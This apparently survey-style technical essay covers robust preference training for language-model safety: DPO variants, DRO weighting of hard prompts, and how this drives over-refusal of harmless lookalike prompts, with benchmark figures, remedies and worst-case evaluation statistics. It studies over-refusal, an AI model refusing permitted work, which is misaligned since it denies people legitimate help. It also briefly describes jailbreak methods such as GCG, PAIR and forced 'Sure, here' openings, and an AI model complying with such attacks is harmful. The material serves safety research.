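Let P be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference, so that ℓ = −log P. At the default setting, β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average P. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by 1 − P, and Dr. DPO multiplies it by P(1 − P), apart from a factor shared by all pairs. When P is 0.05, these multipliers are 0.95 and about 0.05. If the malware puzzle and the Linux question were preference pairs with the refusal marked as better, Dr. DPO would give almost no weight to either, which is right for the Linux question but wrong for the attack.

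Dr. DPO works well when high losses come from wrong labels. Wu and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF and randomly reversed some of the preferences. With 40% reversed, the model ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly after Dr. DPO and 55.2% after DPO. With none reversed, the figures were 66.2% and 63.6%, a gap that Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the dataset. However, random reversals are unrelated to how difficult a prompt is, so these tests don't measure how much it hurts the model to ignore pairs that are hard but correctly labelled.

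### Hedging only against uncertainty in the label

DPO-PRO uses disagreement between annotators instead of the size of the loss. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, leave every prompt's weight unchanged and let the adversary alter only the probability that one response is better than the other. Let v be the estimated probability, for example the share of annotators who prefer a refusal. The adversary may choose any probability u that satisfies

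$$\frac{(u-v)^2}{v(1-v)}\le\rho$$

The adversary moves v by up to √(ρv(1 − v)) in whichever direction raises the loss, stopping at 0 or 1. If 80% of annotators prefer the refusal and ρ = 0.1, v can range from 67% to 93%, and the model with the lowest worst-case loss prefers the refusal with probability 67%. If only 55% of annotators prefer it, the range includes 50%, so the best model has no preference. If all annotators agree, the adversary can't change v and the loss is the same as in DPO.

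DPO-PRO can separate the malware puzzle, a real attack, from the harmless Linux question if annotators agree about the puzzle and disagree about the question. The puzzle then keeps its full training signal, and the question gets a weaker one. But if every annotator makes the same mistake, DPO-PRO treats the wrong label as certain. It also has no effect on ordinary data with one yes-or-no label per pair, unless the developer assumes some error rate. Because it assumes that the prompts are reliable, it gives no extra weight to attacks on which the model fails.

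Kim and colleagues argue that collecting more data makes the prompts more representative but doesn't settle disagreements about preferences. Their experiments give mixed support for hedging only on the label. They trained a small Phi-3 model on general preference data and used a reward model to compare its responses with the dataset's preferred ones. The table shows how often the trained model's response scored higher.

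| Chance of reversing a preference | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

DPO-PRO's advantage was clearest when 60% of the preferences were reversed, but any method that learned less from the preferences would tend to do better in that setting. At 30%, a more plausible error rate, Dr. DPO did best. When GPT-4o-mini compared the responses instead, Dr. DPO won most often at 0% and 30%, and DPO-PRO led only at 60%.

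## Why does weight on harmful prompts cause refusals of harmless ones, and what prevents it?

Even when every label is correct, putting extra weight on harmful prompts can make a model refuse harmless ones. Some harmless prompts look so much like harmful ones that the model can't reliably tell them apart, so it has to treat them alike. The more an error on a harmful prompt counts, the more of these lookalikes the model should refuse.

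### How extra weight lowers the threshold for refusing

Let p be the probability that a prompt is harmful, given everything the model can tell from its wording. Complying is an error with probability p, and refusing is an error with probability 1 − p. If an error on a harmful prompt counts w times as much as a needless refusal, complying has an expected cost of wp and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is therefore better when

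$$wp>1-p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+w}$$

With equal weights, the model should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds 50%. This threshold falls to 20% at w = 4 and to 5% at w = 19.

Suppose 1,000 prompts fall into four types, and the model can recognize the type but nothing more.

| Type of prompt | Harmful | Harmless | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 600 | 0% |
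| Slightly suspicious | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Suspicious | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Openly harmful | 100 | 0 | 100% |

At w = 1, the best rule refuses only the openly harmful prompts. It complies with 50 harmful requests and refuses no harmless ones. At w = 4, it also refuses the suspicious prompts, which prevents 30 harmful responses but adds 70 needless refusals, or about 2.3 for each harmful response prevented. Once w exceeds 9, it refuses the slightly suspicious prompts too. That prevents the last 20 harmful responses but adds 180 needless refusals, or 9 for each harmful response prevented.

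A model trained with cross-entropy learns a probability of refusing instead of a yes-or-no rule. If a fraction p of similar prompts are harmful and harmful prompts have weight w, the loss is lowest when the model refuses with probability wp/(wp + 1 − p). For the slightly suspicious prompts, raising w from 1 to 4 raises this probability from 10% to 31%, so needless refusals increase even on prompts below the refusal threshold.

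The mix of training data has the same effect as explicit weights. If half the training prompts are harmful but 5% of the prompts users send are, the odds that a prompt is harmful are 19 times as high in training as in use. The model then behaves as if the weight w were 19, even though the developer weighted every example equally.

A low threshold can be right. If a harmful response does four times as much damage as a needless refusal, for example, w should be 4. But DRO sets the weights according to the model's losses, which don't measure that damage. It also puts the most weight on harmful prompts that the model fails to recognize, which tend to be the ones that most resemble harmless prompts. The threshold therefore falls furthest for prompts written in the styles that attackers use to disguise harmful requests. This would fit the results for AdvGame's Llama model, which after training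 refused many more of WildJailbreak's elaborate harmless prompts but fewer of XSTest's simple questions.

If the model could recognize every harmful prompt, p would always be 0 or 1 and w would make no difference.

### An ambiguity set with only harmful prompts

If the ambiguity set contains only distributions over harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything has a worst-case loss of zero. No choice of α, ρ or τ changes this. Needless refusals add nothing to the loss, so w is effectively infinite and the threshold is zero.

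Fine-tuning may stop short of this extreme, because it starts from a model that answers most requests and the gradients shrink once the model refuses the harmful prompts. But nothing in the objective prevents further refusals. WARDEN's largest drop in harmless-query scores came with CAPO, which uses no helpful data.

A developer can keep the model from refusing everything by adding the average loss on harmless prompts to the objective. But if the adversary reweights only the harmful prompts, hard harmless prompts still get no extra weight. In the example, a model that refuses all 70 suspicious but harmless prompts is wrong on only 8% of the 850 harmless ones, because 600 of them are ordinary prompts. Generic harmless data may contain almost no suspicious prompts, in which case refusing them adds even less to the average loss.

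### Learning to refuse harmless wording

A harmful training prompt also contains harmless words, which the model can learn to associate with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* calls such words refusal triggers. In one of its examples, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents leads the model to associate refusal with filing cabinets and offices as well as with theft.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o strip the harmful content from each training prompt. The filing-cabinet request became a question about how to retrieve the documents legally and securely. They kept a stripped prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. They then made versions that were progressively less like the original, and gave them all to a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been removed. The table shows how often the model refused.

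| Test prompts | Before safety training | Harmful data only | Harmful data at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Stripped, one detail may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Stripped, several details may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column is better evidence than the middle one that particular words caused the refusals. In the last column, harmless examples had the other 0.8 of the weight, and refusals fell as the test prompts became less like the harmful training data. The middle column doesn't show that particular words were the cause, since a model that had learned to refuse everything would give much the same results.

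The last column also shows why the overall weights can be misleading. Harmful data had a quarter of the weight of harmless data, so w = 0.25 and the threshold should have been 80%. But if the only training prompts about filing cabinets are harmful, every similarly worded example trains the model to refuse. The relevant balance is between harmful and harmless examples with similar wording.

The study also found that, in the internal representations of a safety-trained Llama 2 model, the everyday requests it refused were closer to the stripped prompts than the ones it answered were. This is only a correlation, but it fits the refusal rates.

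Names of social groups may also trigger refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, an earlier Llama model refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. Hateful prompts often name these groups, so a model trained to refuse such prompts could learn to refuse based on the names. However, the audit measured finished models and didn't trace the refusals to particular training data.

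### How often do models refuse harmless prompts?

XSTest and OR-Bench are the usual tests of over-refusal. XSTest pairs harmless questions that sound alarming with similar questions that are unsafe. Its categories include words with two meanings, figures of speech and violent verbs with harmless targets. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest with prompts such as a question about how to strangle a tangle of Christmas lights. The unsafe counterpart replaces the lights with a person.

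OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models often refuse. It has a hard subset that is still difficult for strong models, and a set of toxic prompts. The unsafe prompts in both tests are necessary because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The rates below are for OR-Bench.

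| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts that drew an unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). This is consistent with the threshold effect, which describes the effect of reweighting one model's training, because different models also differ in how well they recognize harm. Qwen's low rates on both measures suggest that it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones well, while Airavata's high rates suggest that it doesn't.

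XSTest scores again vary between papers. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of XSTest's prompts, but in the DAT experiments it complied with only 66% of the harmless ones. The two teams may have used different prompts, instructions to the model or definitions of refusal. Partial refusals are one source of disagreement. Yuan, Nie and colleagues graded responses by hand and found that DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 12.8% of harmless prompts and partly refused another 8.3%.

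Recent Claude models refuse very few harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, uses the company's own prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas instead of XSTest or OR-Bench. It gives results for each model on its own and for the claude.ai app, which adds a system prompt that includes safety guidance.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests: model alone | claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests: model alone | claude.ai |
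|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.7% | 99.5% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 98.5% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 99.2% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.9% | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four models, the app's responses were safer but included more needless refusals, as we would expect from a lower threshold. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose Fable 5.1 receives 100,000 requests like those in the tests, and 1% of them are harmful. The app would then prevent about 49 harmful responses and add about 337 needless refusals, roughly seven for each harmful response prevented.

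A model that rarely refuses these harmless prompts may still refuse others more often. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Some models that accept audio refuse harmless prompts far more often. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in such models, measured rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni.

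The system card's figures also leave out the separate safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, so a user can meet many refusals even if the underlying model makes almost none. At the launch of Fable 5 in June, these safeguards redirected some requests to an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that they were tuned conservatively and sometimes caught harmless requests, but reports that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports higher rates among outside testers, with the older model taking over on about 8% of one group's tasks and another group reporting refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% while still blocking areas such as virology.

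### Adding matched harmless prompts

If a model learns to refuse the harmless wording in harmful prompts, developers can add harmless prompts with the same wording, so that only the harmful part of each request predicts whether the target is a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this by using the stripped prompts, paired with helpful answers, as the harmless part of the training data. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, again for the Llama 3 model without safety training.

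| Test | Before safety training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | |
| GSM-8k (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1k (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Koala (everyday requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| **Harmful prompts not refused** | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
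| JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples greatly reduced needless refusals, even though there were about 90 times fewer of them, but they also raised attack success by 2 to 7 points. The model still refused more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts, so matching helped much less on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones than on mathematics.

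Keeping refusals low required harmless examples that closely matched the original requests. When the examples could drop one detail from the original request, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with the generic data, but attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. A developer can therefore use closer matches to get fewer refusals or looser ones to get fewer harmful responses.

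The mathematics result is harder to explain, because school arithmetic has little in common with harmful requests. Shared wording is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the model refused 95.8% of the problems. The model apparently shifted towards refusal in general, and the generic data didn't prevent it. A Qwen model trained on the same generic data refused only 30.4% of the problems, so such a shift isn't inevitable. The very large improvement on GSM-8k may therefore overstate what matched data would gain a developer whose model has shifted less.

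For all these figures, the study counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no such phrase. This method misclassifies helpful answers that include such phrases as refusals, and safe replies that lack them as successful attacks. Some of the measured rise in attack success could come from harmless replies. These errors can't easily explain a gap as large as the one on GSM-8k, but they make the smaller differences uncertain.

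Matched data can also introduce label noise. GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and checked them, so if it mistakenly passed a stripped prompt that was still harmful, the model being fine-tuned would learn to comply with a harmful request.

### Treating harmless prompts as a protected group

Another remedy is to let the adversary weight harmless prompts too. In group DRO with two groups, harmful and harmless, refusing everything has a worst-case loss of 1 instead of 0. The adversary increases the weight on harmless prompts whenever the model refuses too many of them, so the developer doesn't have to choose w in advance.

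In the example with 1,000 prompts, the best solution refuses all the suspicious prompts and about 15% of the slightly suspicious ones. The model then makes errors on 11.4% of harmful prompts and 11.4% of harmless ones. All the errors on harmless prompts are refusals of lookalikes, because the model never refuses an ordinary prompt. It refuses 39% of the 250 harmless lookalikes, which can't be seen from the 11.4% average for all harmless prompts.

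Making the harmless lookalikes a separate group halves their refusal rate to 19.4%, but it also raises the model's compliance with harmful prompts from 11.4% to 19.4%. Group DRO can shift errors from one group to another, but it can't remove errors that occur because the model can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Equal error rates may also be the wrong goal. A developer who considers harmful responses four times as bad as refusals of harmless prompts could multiply the harmful group's loss by four, but that means choosing a weight by hand again. The harmless group's loss can also be high because some of its prompts are harmful and mislabelled, in which case the adversary's extra weight on that group trains the model to answer requests it should refuse.

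There is little direct evidence for this remedy. Ramesh and colleagues suggested such groups, but their results on opinion surveys don't show what would happen to refusals.

### Staying close to the original model

If the original model answered harmless prompts, a KL penalty should help preserve those answers, but it limits useful changes as well.

Suppose the original model refuses a harmless lookalike 2% of the time, and the judge mistakenly gives a refusal 1 more point of reward than an answer. The best model multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty coefficient, so it refuses 13% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1. The stronger penalty prevents most of the damage from the wrong reward. But β = 0.5 can also leave harmful responses too common, as in the earlier example where they fell only from 50% to 12%.

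The penalty also depends on which prompts the developer uses to calculate it. If all of them are harmful, it measures change on the prompts where the developer wants the model to change. It then protects harmless prompts only indirectly, through parameters that both kinds of prompt share. Including harmless prompts in the training mix fixes this, and lookalikes are again the most useful.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* compares supervised training with reinforcement learning that uses a KL penalty, on the same Llama 3 model and with the same generic harmless data. After reinforcement learning, the model refused 0% of GSM-8k prompts, compared with 95.8% after supervised training, and 6.7% of Koala prompts instead of 57.2%. However, it still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and attack success on SORRY-Bench was 8.2% instead of 1.4%. Reinforcement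 learning also uses a different loss and trains on the model's own responses, so the penalty may have had little to do with the difference.

A weak penalty isn't enough. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. They wanted the model to consider harmful interpretations in its private reasoning and then give a safe answer. Their first version used one reward for the whole output to combine both goals. The model's reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and its answers to those prompts became less helpful.

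Their final version rewards the reasoning and the answer separately. Kim and Kumar argue that exploring harmful interpretations helps the model distinguish real threats from ambiguous requests, and they report that it balances safety and refusals better than other open models of its size. If their explanation is right, the method makes the model's estimate of p more accurate instead of moving the threshold. That could reduce both kinds of error, but the method requires training the model to write out harmful ideas before it answers.

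Developers can also reduce needless refusals after training. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that when a model needlessly refuses, words that would begin a helpful answer are still among its likely next tokens. Its method adjusts the probabilities of refusal tokens as the model writes. Across five datasets, this reduced refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 10.35% on average and increased refusals of malicious prompts by 0.13%.

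### Training the attacker to provoke refusals

A fixed set of matched prompts may become outdated as the model changes. An attacker like AdvGame's, which also tries to provoke needless refusals, can keep writing new prompts. The ambiguity set then includes hard harmless prompts as well as hard harmful ones.

For example, suppose an untrained attacker uses plain wording for 90% of harmless requests and alarming wording for the other 10%. The defender never refuses the plain version and refuses the alarming one 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for each refusal and β = 0.1, the best attacker uses the alarming version 98% of the time. The defender then trains on many more of the harmless prompts it wrongly refuses. Once it learns to answer them, the attacker has to find other wordings that provoke refusals.

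The evidence for this is mixed, since AdvGame reduced compliance with harmless prompts only slightly on Qwen but by a lot on Llama. Both versions trained the attacker to provoke refusals, so the results don't show how much worse compliance would have been without that training. The method also takes more compute than training on a fixed dataset, because the developer has to run the attacker and a judge throughout training.

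An attacker can provoke a refusal by turning a harmless request into a harmful one, which the defender would be right to refuse. If the judge misses the change, training rewards the attacker for the rewrite and penalizes the defender for refusing. Over time, the attacker may produce more of these rewrites because they reliably cause refusals.

### Giving partial answers instead of refusing

In all the remedies so far, the model's only options are to comply or refuse. When it is uncertain, it could instead give a partial answer. For example, it might explain how a type of attack works in general but leave out the steps for carrying one out.

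Suppose a partial answer is 0.4 times as bad as a refusal for a harmless user and gives a harmful user no useful help. A partial answer is then better than a full one when wp > 0.4(1 − p), which at w = 4 means when p is above about 9%. In the earlier example, the model would give partial answers to both suspicious types. This would prevent all the harmful responses and give partial answers to 250 harmless requests, for a total loss of 250 × 0.4 = 100. With only full answers and refusals, the best rule had 70 needless refusals and 20 harmful responses, for a total loss of 70 + 4 × 20 = 150.

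OpenAI's safe-completions method trains GPT-5 to make this kind of choice. The reward is safety multiplied by helpfulness, so a safe partial answer can score well. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI count safe alternatives and well-explained refusals as indirect help, so the model is rewarded for being useful even when it can't do what the user asked. They judge the safety of the answer instead of inferring the user's intent.

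To test the approach, they trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, divided into benign, malicious and dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). Safe completions improved safety on dual-use requests and left it about the same on the others. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests, and by more than 1 point on a 4-point scale for malicious ones.

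That last gain is weak evidence about over-refusal, because a bare refusal gets the lowest possible helpfulness score and this method trains the model to add something useful to its refusals. The small improvement on benign requests is more relevant. On 620 prompts about biological risks, some of them harmless lookalikes, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the refusal-trained one and scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness. These tests measured helpfulness rather than the share of harmless requests refused.

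Human reviewers gave similar results. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a check on the company's automated judges.

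In the matched comparison, the safe-completion model gave unsafe responses slightly more often to malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less severe, since the model's unsafe responses were generally less harmful. But a partial answer can still reveal something useful, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above.

Some harmless users also get less help than before. Yuan and colleagues describe a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, which could have come from someone planning a fireworks display. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave the full calculation. GPT-5 withheld the numbers and suggested professional standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. A test that counts only outright refusals might miss this, although a legitimate user would not get the answer they asked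 for.

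## How can one tell whether worst-case performance improved?

Worst-case performance depends on the few prompts that a model handles worst, so measuring it takes more test data than measuring an average. Developers also have to choose among the models that training produces, and if they choose by average validation loss, as is usual, they can end up with one that has poor worst-case performance.

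### What a small test can rule out

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on 40 harmful requests, so each harmful response added 2.5 percentage points to the success rate of an attack. Several of their models had no failures under some attacks. If a model fails on a fraction p of such requests, and the requests are independent, the probability of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

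$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With n = 40, this is 7.2%. A model with a measured rate of 0% could still fail on one request in 14.

The usual error bars show no uncertainty when the measured failure rate p is zero, because their formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), then gives zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Bayesian or Wilson intervals instead. In its simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. For no failures in 40, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 8.8%.

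Most public test sets are small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) list the sizes of the common ones in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, and the other columns below follow from those sizes.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | One failure adds | Highest rate not ruled out by zero failures | Prompts in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench subset used for WARDEN | 40 | 2.5 points | 7.2% | 2 |
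| JailbreakBench | 100 | 1 point | 3.0% | 5 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 200 | 0.5 points | 1.5% | 10 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.3 points | 1.0% | about 16 |
| HarmBench, all prompts | 400 | 0.25 points | 0.7% | 20 |

Best-of-N attacks had a 0% success rate against DAT on 100 behaviours, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. That limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, not to new styles of attack.

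The 160 tests by Zhang and colleagues aren't independent, because they used four kinds of attack on each request, and a request that works with one attack is more likely to work with another. If results on the same request had a correlation of 0.5, the 160 tests would be about as informative as 64 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for this kind of clustering still gave confidence intervals that were too narrow in small evaluations.

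### Why the tail needs more data

With α = 0.05 and 200 prompts, the CVaR is the mean of the ten highest losses. Suppose a judge scores one response per prompt, giving four harmful responses a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0. The average loss is 4/200, or 0.02, and the CVaR is 4/10, or 0.4. The 95% Wilson interval for the average is 0.008 to 0.05. Dividing it by α gives an interval of 0.16 to 1 for the CVaR, which covers most of the possible range.

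Graded losses help, but the tail is still harder to measure than the mean. If η is the threshold for the worst fraction α and s is the standard deviation of the losses above it, the standard error of the CVaR is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)(\text{CVaR}-\eta)^2}{\alpha n}}$$

With a CVaR of 0.6, η = 0.3 and s = 0.2, the standard error of the CVaR on 200 prompts is 0.11. If the standard deviation of all the losses is 0.15, the standard error of the mean is 0.011. Measuring the CVaR as precisely as the mean would take about 110 times as many prompts, or about 22,000.

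Even that calculation assumes that extreme losses are rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) requires such an assumption for its CVaR bounds but not for its quantile bounds. The fraction of harmful responses satisfies the assumption, but cross-entropy may not because it has no upper limit.

Choosing the worst prompts also exaggerates their losses if the tester samples only a few responses to each. Suppose each of the 200 prompts draws a harmful response 10% of the time, so the true CVaR is 0.1. With five responses per prompt, about 16 prompts will draw at least two harmful responses by chance, and the ten highest measured losses will average about 0.4. Sampling fresh responses to those ten prompts removes the exaggeration, although other prompts may have higher true losses.

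By contrast, 200 prompts can be enough to compare averages. *GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark of that size, reported 95% intervals for attack success rates that averaged 6.2 points wide, while the gaps between attack methods typically exceeded 10 points.

A test needs more prompts when the models fail less often and the gap between them is smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 50% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 55 prompts for each model. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 900. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the 900 to about 320 in the best case, where the safer model fails only on prompts that the other model also fails on.

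In WARDEN's results, successful plain requests on Mistral-7B with CAPO fell from 27 to 13 out of 40, which is too large a drop to be explained by the choice of prompts. But on Llama-3-8B with CAT, the re-solved version reduced successful GCG attacks from nine to seven, which could easily be chance.

Large tests with strong attacks take a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG, at its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model per prompt. They accept that small tests can reveal large effects, and suggest using a small fixed subset during development and the full set for the main claims.

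### Choosing a model from a training run

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later choose one. With average-loss training, they normally choose the checkpoint with the lowest average loss on held-out validation data. This is the wrong criterion for a robust objective, because a model can have a low average loss and still fail on a small group of prompts.

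Michel and colleagues measured the difference on their movie-review task with a misleading cue. When they chose the checkpoint with the lowest average error, its accuracy on the worst group was 0%. When they used group labels to choose from the same kind of run, it was 51%. Since such labels are often missing, they developed a rule for parametric DRO that uses the adversaries from training:

1. Save the adversary at each checkpoint, as well as the initial one.
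2. Discard any adversary whose estimated KL divergence from the data exceeds log 10, or about 2.3. An adversary at this limit could put all its weight on a tenth of the data.
3. Measure every checkpoint's validation loss under every remaining adversary, multiplying each example's loss by q_ψ/q_ψ₀ as in training.
4. Choose the checkpoint whose highest loss is lowest.

Suppose training produces two checkpoints with these losses.

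| Adversary | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (average loss) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Saved with checkpoint 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Saved with checkpoint 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Checkpoint 1 has the lower average loss. It also looks better if each checkpoint is tested only against its own adversary, with a loss of 0.5 compared with 0.7 for checkpoint 2. But checkpoint 1's highest loss is 1.4, so the rule selects checkpoint 2.

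On the movie reviews, this rule gave 31% accuracy on the worst group, or 25% without the KL limit. A version that stores only the best checkpoint so far and compares each new one with it reached 32%. The standard deviations between runs were 10 to 13 points, so the rule clearly beat average error, but the differences between its versions could be due to chance. Michel and colleagues also used the rule to choose training settings, by pooling the adversaries from the runs they were comparing. This gave 36%, compared with 31% for average error, but that gain is much less certain.

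A safety developer could save every version of the attacker and test each defender checkpoint on new prompts from all of them. This would catch a defender that has become vulnerable again to attacks that the latest attacker no longer uses. The highest loss found this way can still underestimate the worst-case loss, because the saved attackers may not generate the prompts on which the defender does worst.

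Better model selection can raise worst-group accuracy as much as a better training objective. Michel and colleagues trained BERT to classify about 100,000 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and grouped the tweets by label and dialect. Without group labels, accuracy on the worst group was 20% for average-loss training and 30% for parametric DRO. Using group labels only to select the model raised the average-loss result to 34%.

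Zhai and colleagues found no good substitute for group labels when they tested *DORO* on the CelebA photos. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four ways of choosing the checkpoint.

| Training | Group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR | Lowest trimmed CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.5% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 38.8% |
| CVaR, trimmed | 72.2% | 45.4% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
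| Chi-square | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Chi-square, trimmed | 65.4% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

With group labels, trimmed CVaR beat averaging by 18 points. Without them, averaging did best under all three criteria, though its lead was small when Zhai and colleagues selected by average accuracy. The advantage of robust training therefore depended on having group labels.

Selecting models by CVaR fails because CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss. For example, it would favor a model with a CVaR of 1.0 and a worst-group loss of 0.9 over one with a CVaR of 1.2 and a worst-group loss of 0.4. Zhai and colleagues argue that, without some assumption about the groups, no selection criterion can be guaranteed to beat average accuracy.

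Rough groups may be good enough. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites a loss of over 20 points of worst-group accuracy from selecting models by average accuracy. When group labels are missing, it selects by accuracy on the worst class. For safety data, the classes could be harmful and harmless prompts. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) divides the validation data further by combining the true labels with the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier. A safety developer could use a classifier that reacts only to alarming words, which would separate disguised harmful requests and alarming but harmless questions from the easier prompts.

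Small groups make any worst-group criterion noisy. If a model fails on 10% of prompts in each of ten categories, and each category has ten test prompts, there is a 52% chance that at least one category will show a failure rate of 30% or more. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that, with many groups, choosing settings by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single worst group. For their final tests on tweets, Michel and colleagues merged all groups with fewer than 100 examples.

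### What a fair comparison reports

To show that weighting hard prompts helped, a developer needs an average-loss baseline with the same tuning and the same total compute, including any used by the method's attacker and judge. Otherwise the gain may come from extra training or a luckier choice of settings. Suppose 20 settings all have a true failure rate of 10%, and their test results are independent. There is an 81% chance that at least one of them will fail on at most one of 40 validation prompts. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) reports that discarding examples until all groups were the same size came within 1.7 points of group DRO on average, and that finding the best model was seven times faster.

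Repeating training with different random seeds shows whether a difference between methods is larger than the variation between runs. A significance test over prompts can't show this. For example, GCG succeeded on one of 40 requests against the released version of CAT on Llama-3-8B and on nine of 40 against a retrained version. The difference would be statistically significant over prompts, even though both models are CAT. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. With five runs of each method, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

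Results by category show whether any category got worse while the average improved. The developer should choose the categories before testing and report the number of prompts in each, since it's easy to find a large improvement by chance in one of many small categories.

Testing a model against kinds of attack that weren't used in training shows whether it has learned to resist only familiar ones. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a model trained against GCG. It also resisted other attacks that try to force a set opening such as "Sure, here", but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which relies less on a fixed phrase. They also found that several safety-trained models gave that opening an extremely low probability even when asked for a harmless blog post. A low success rate for attacks that aim for this opening may therefore mean only that the model avoids those words.

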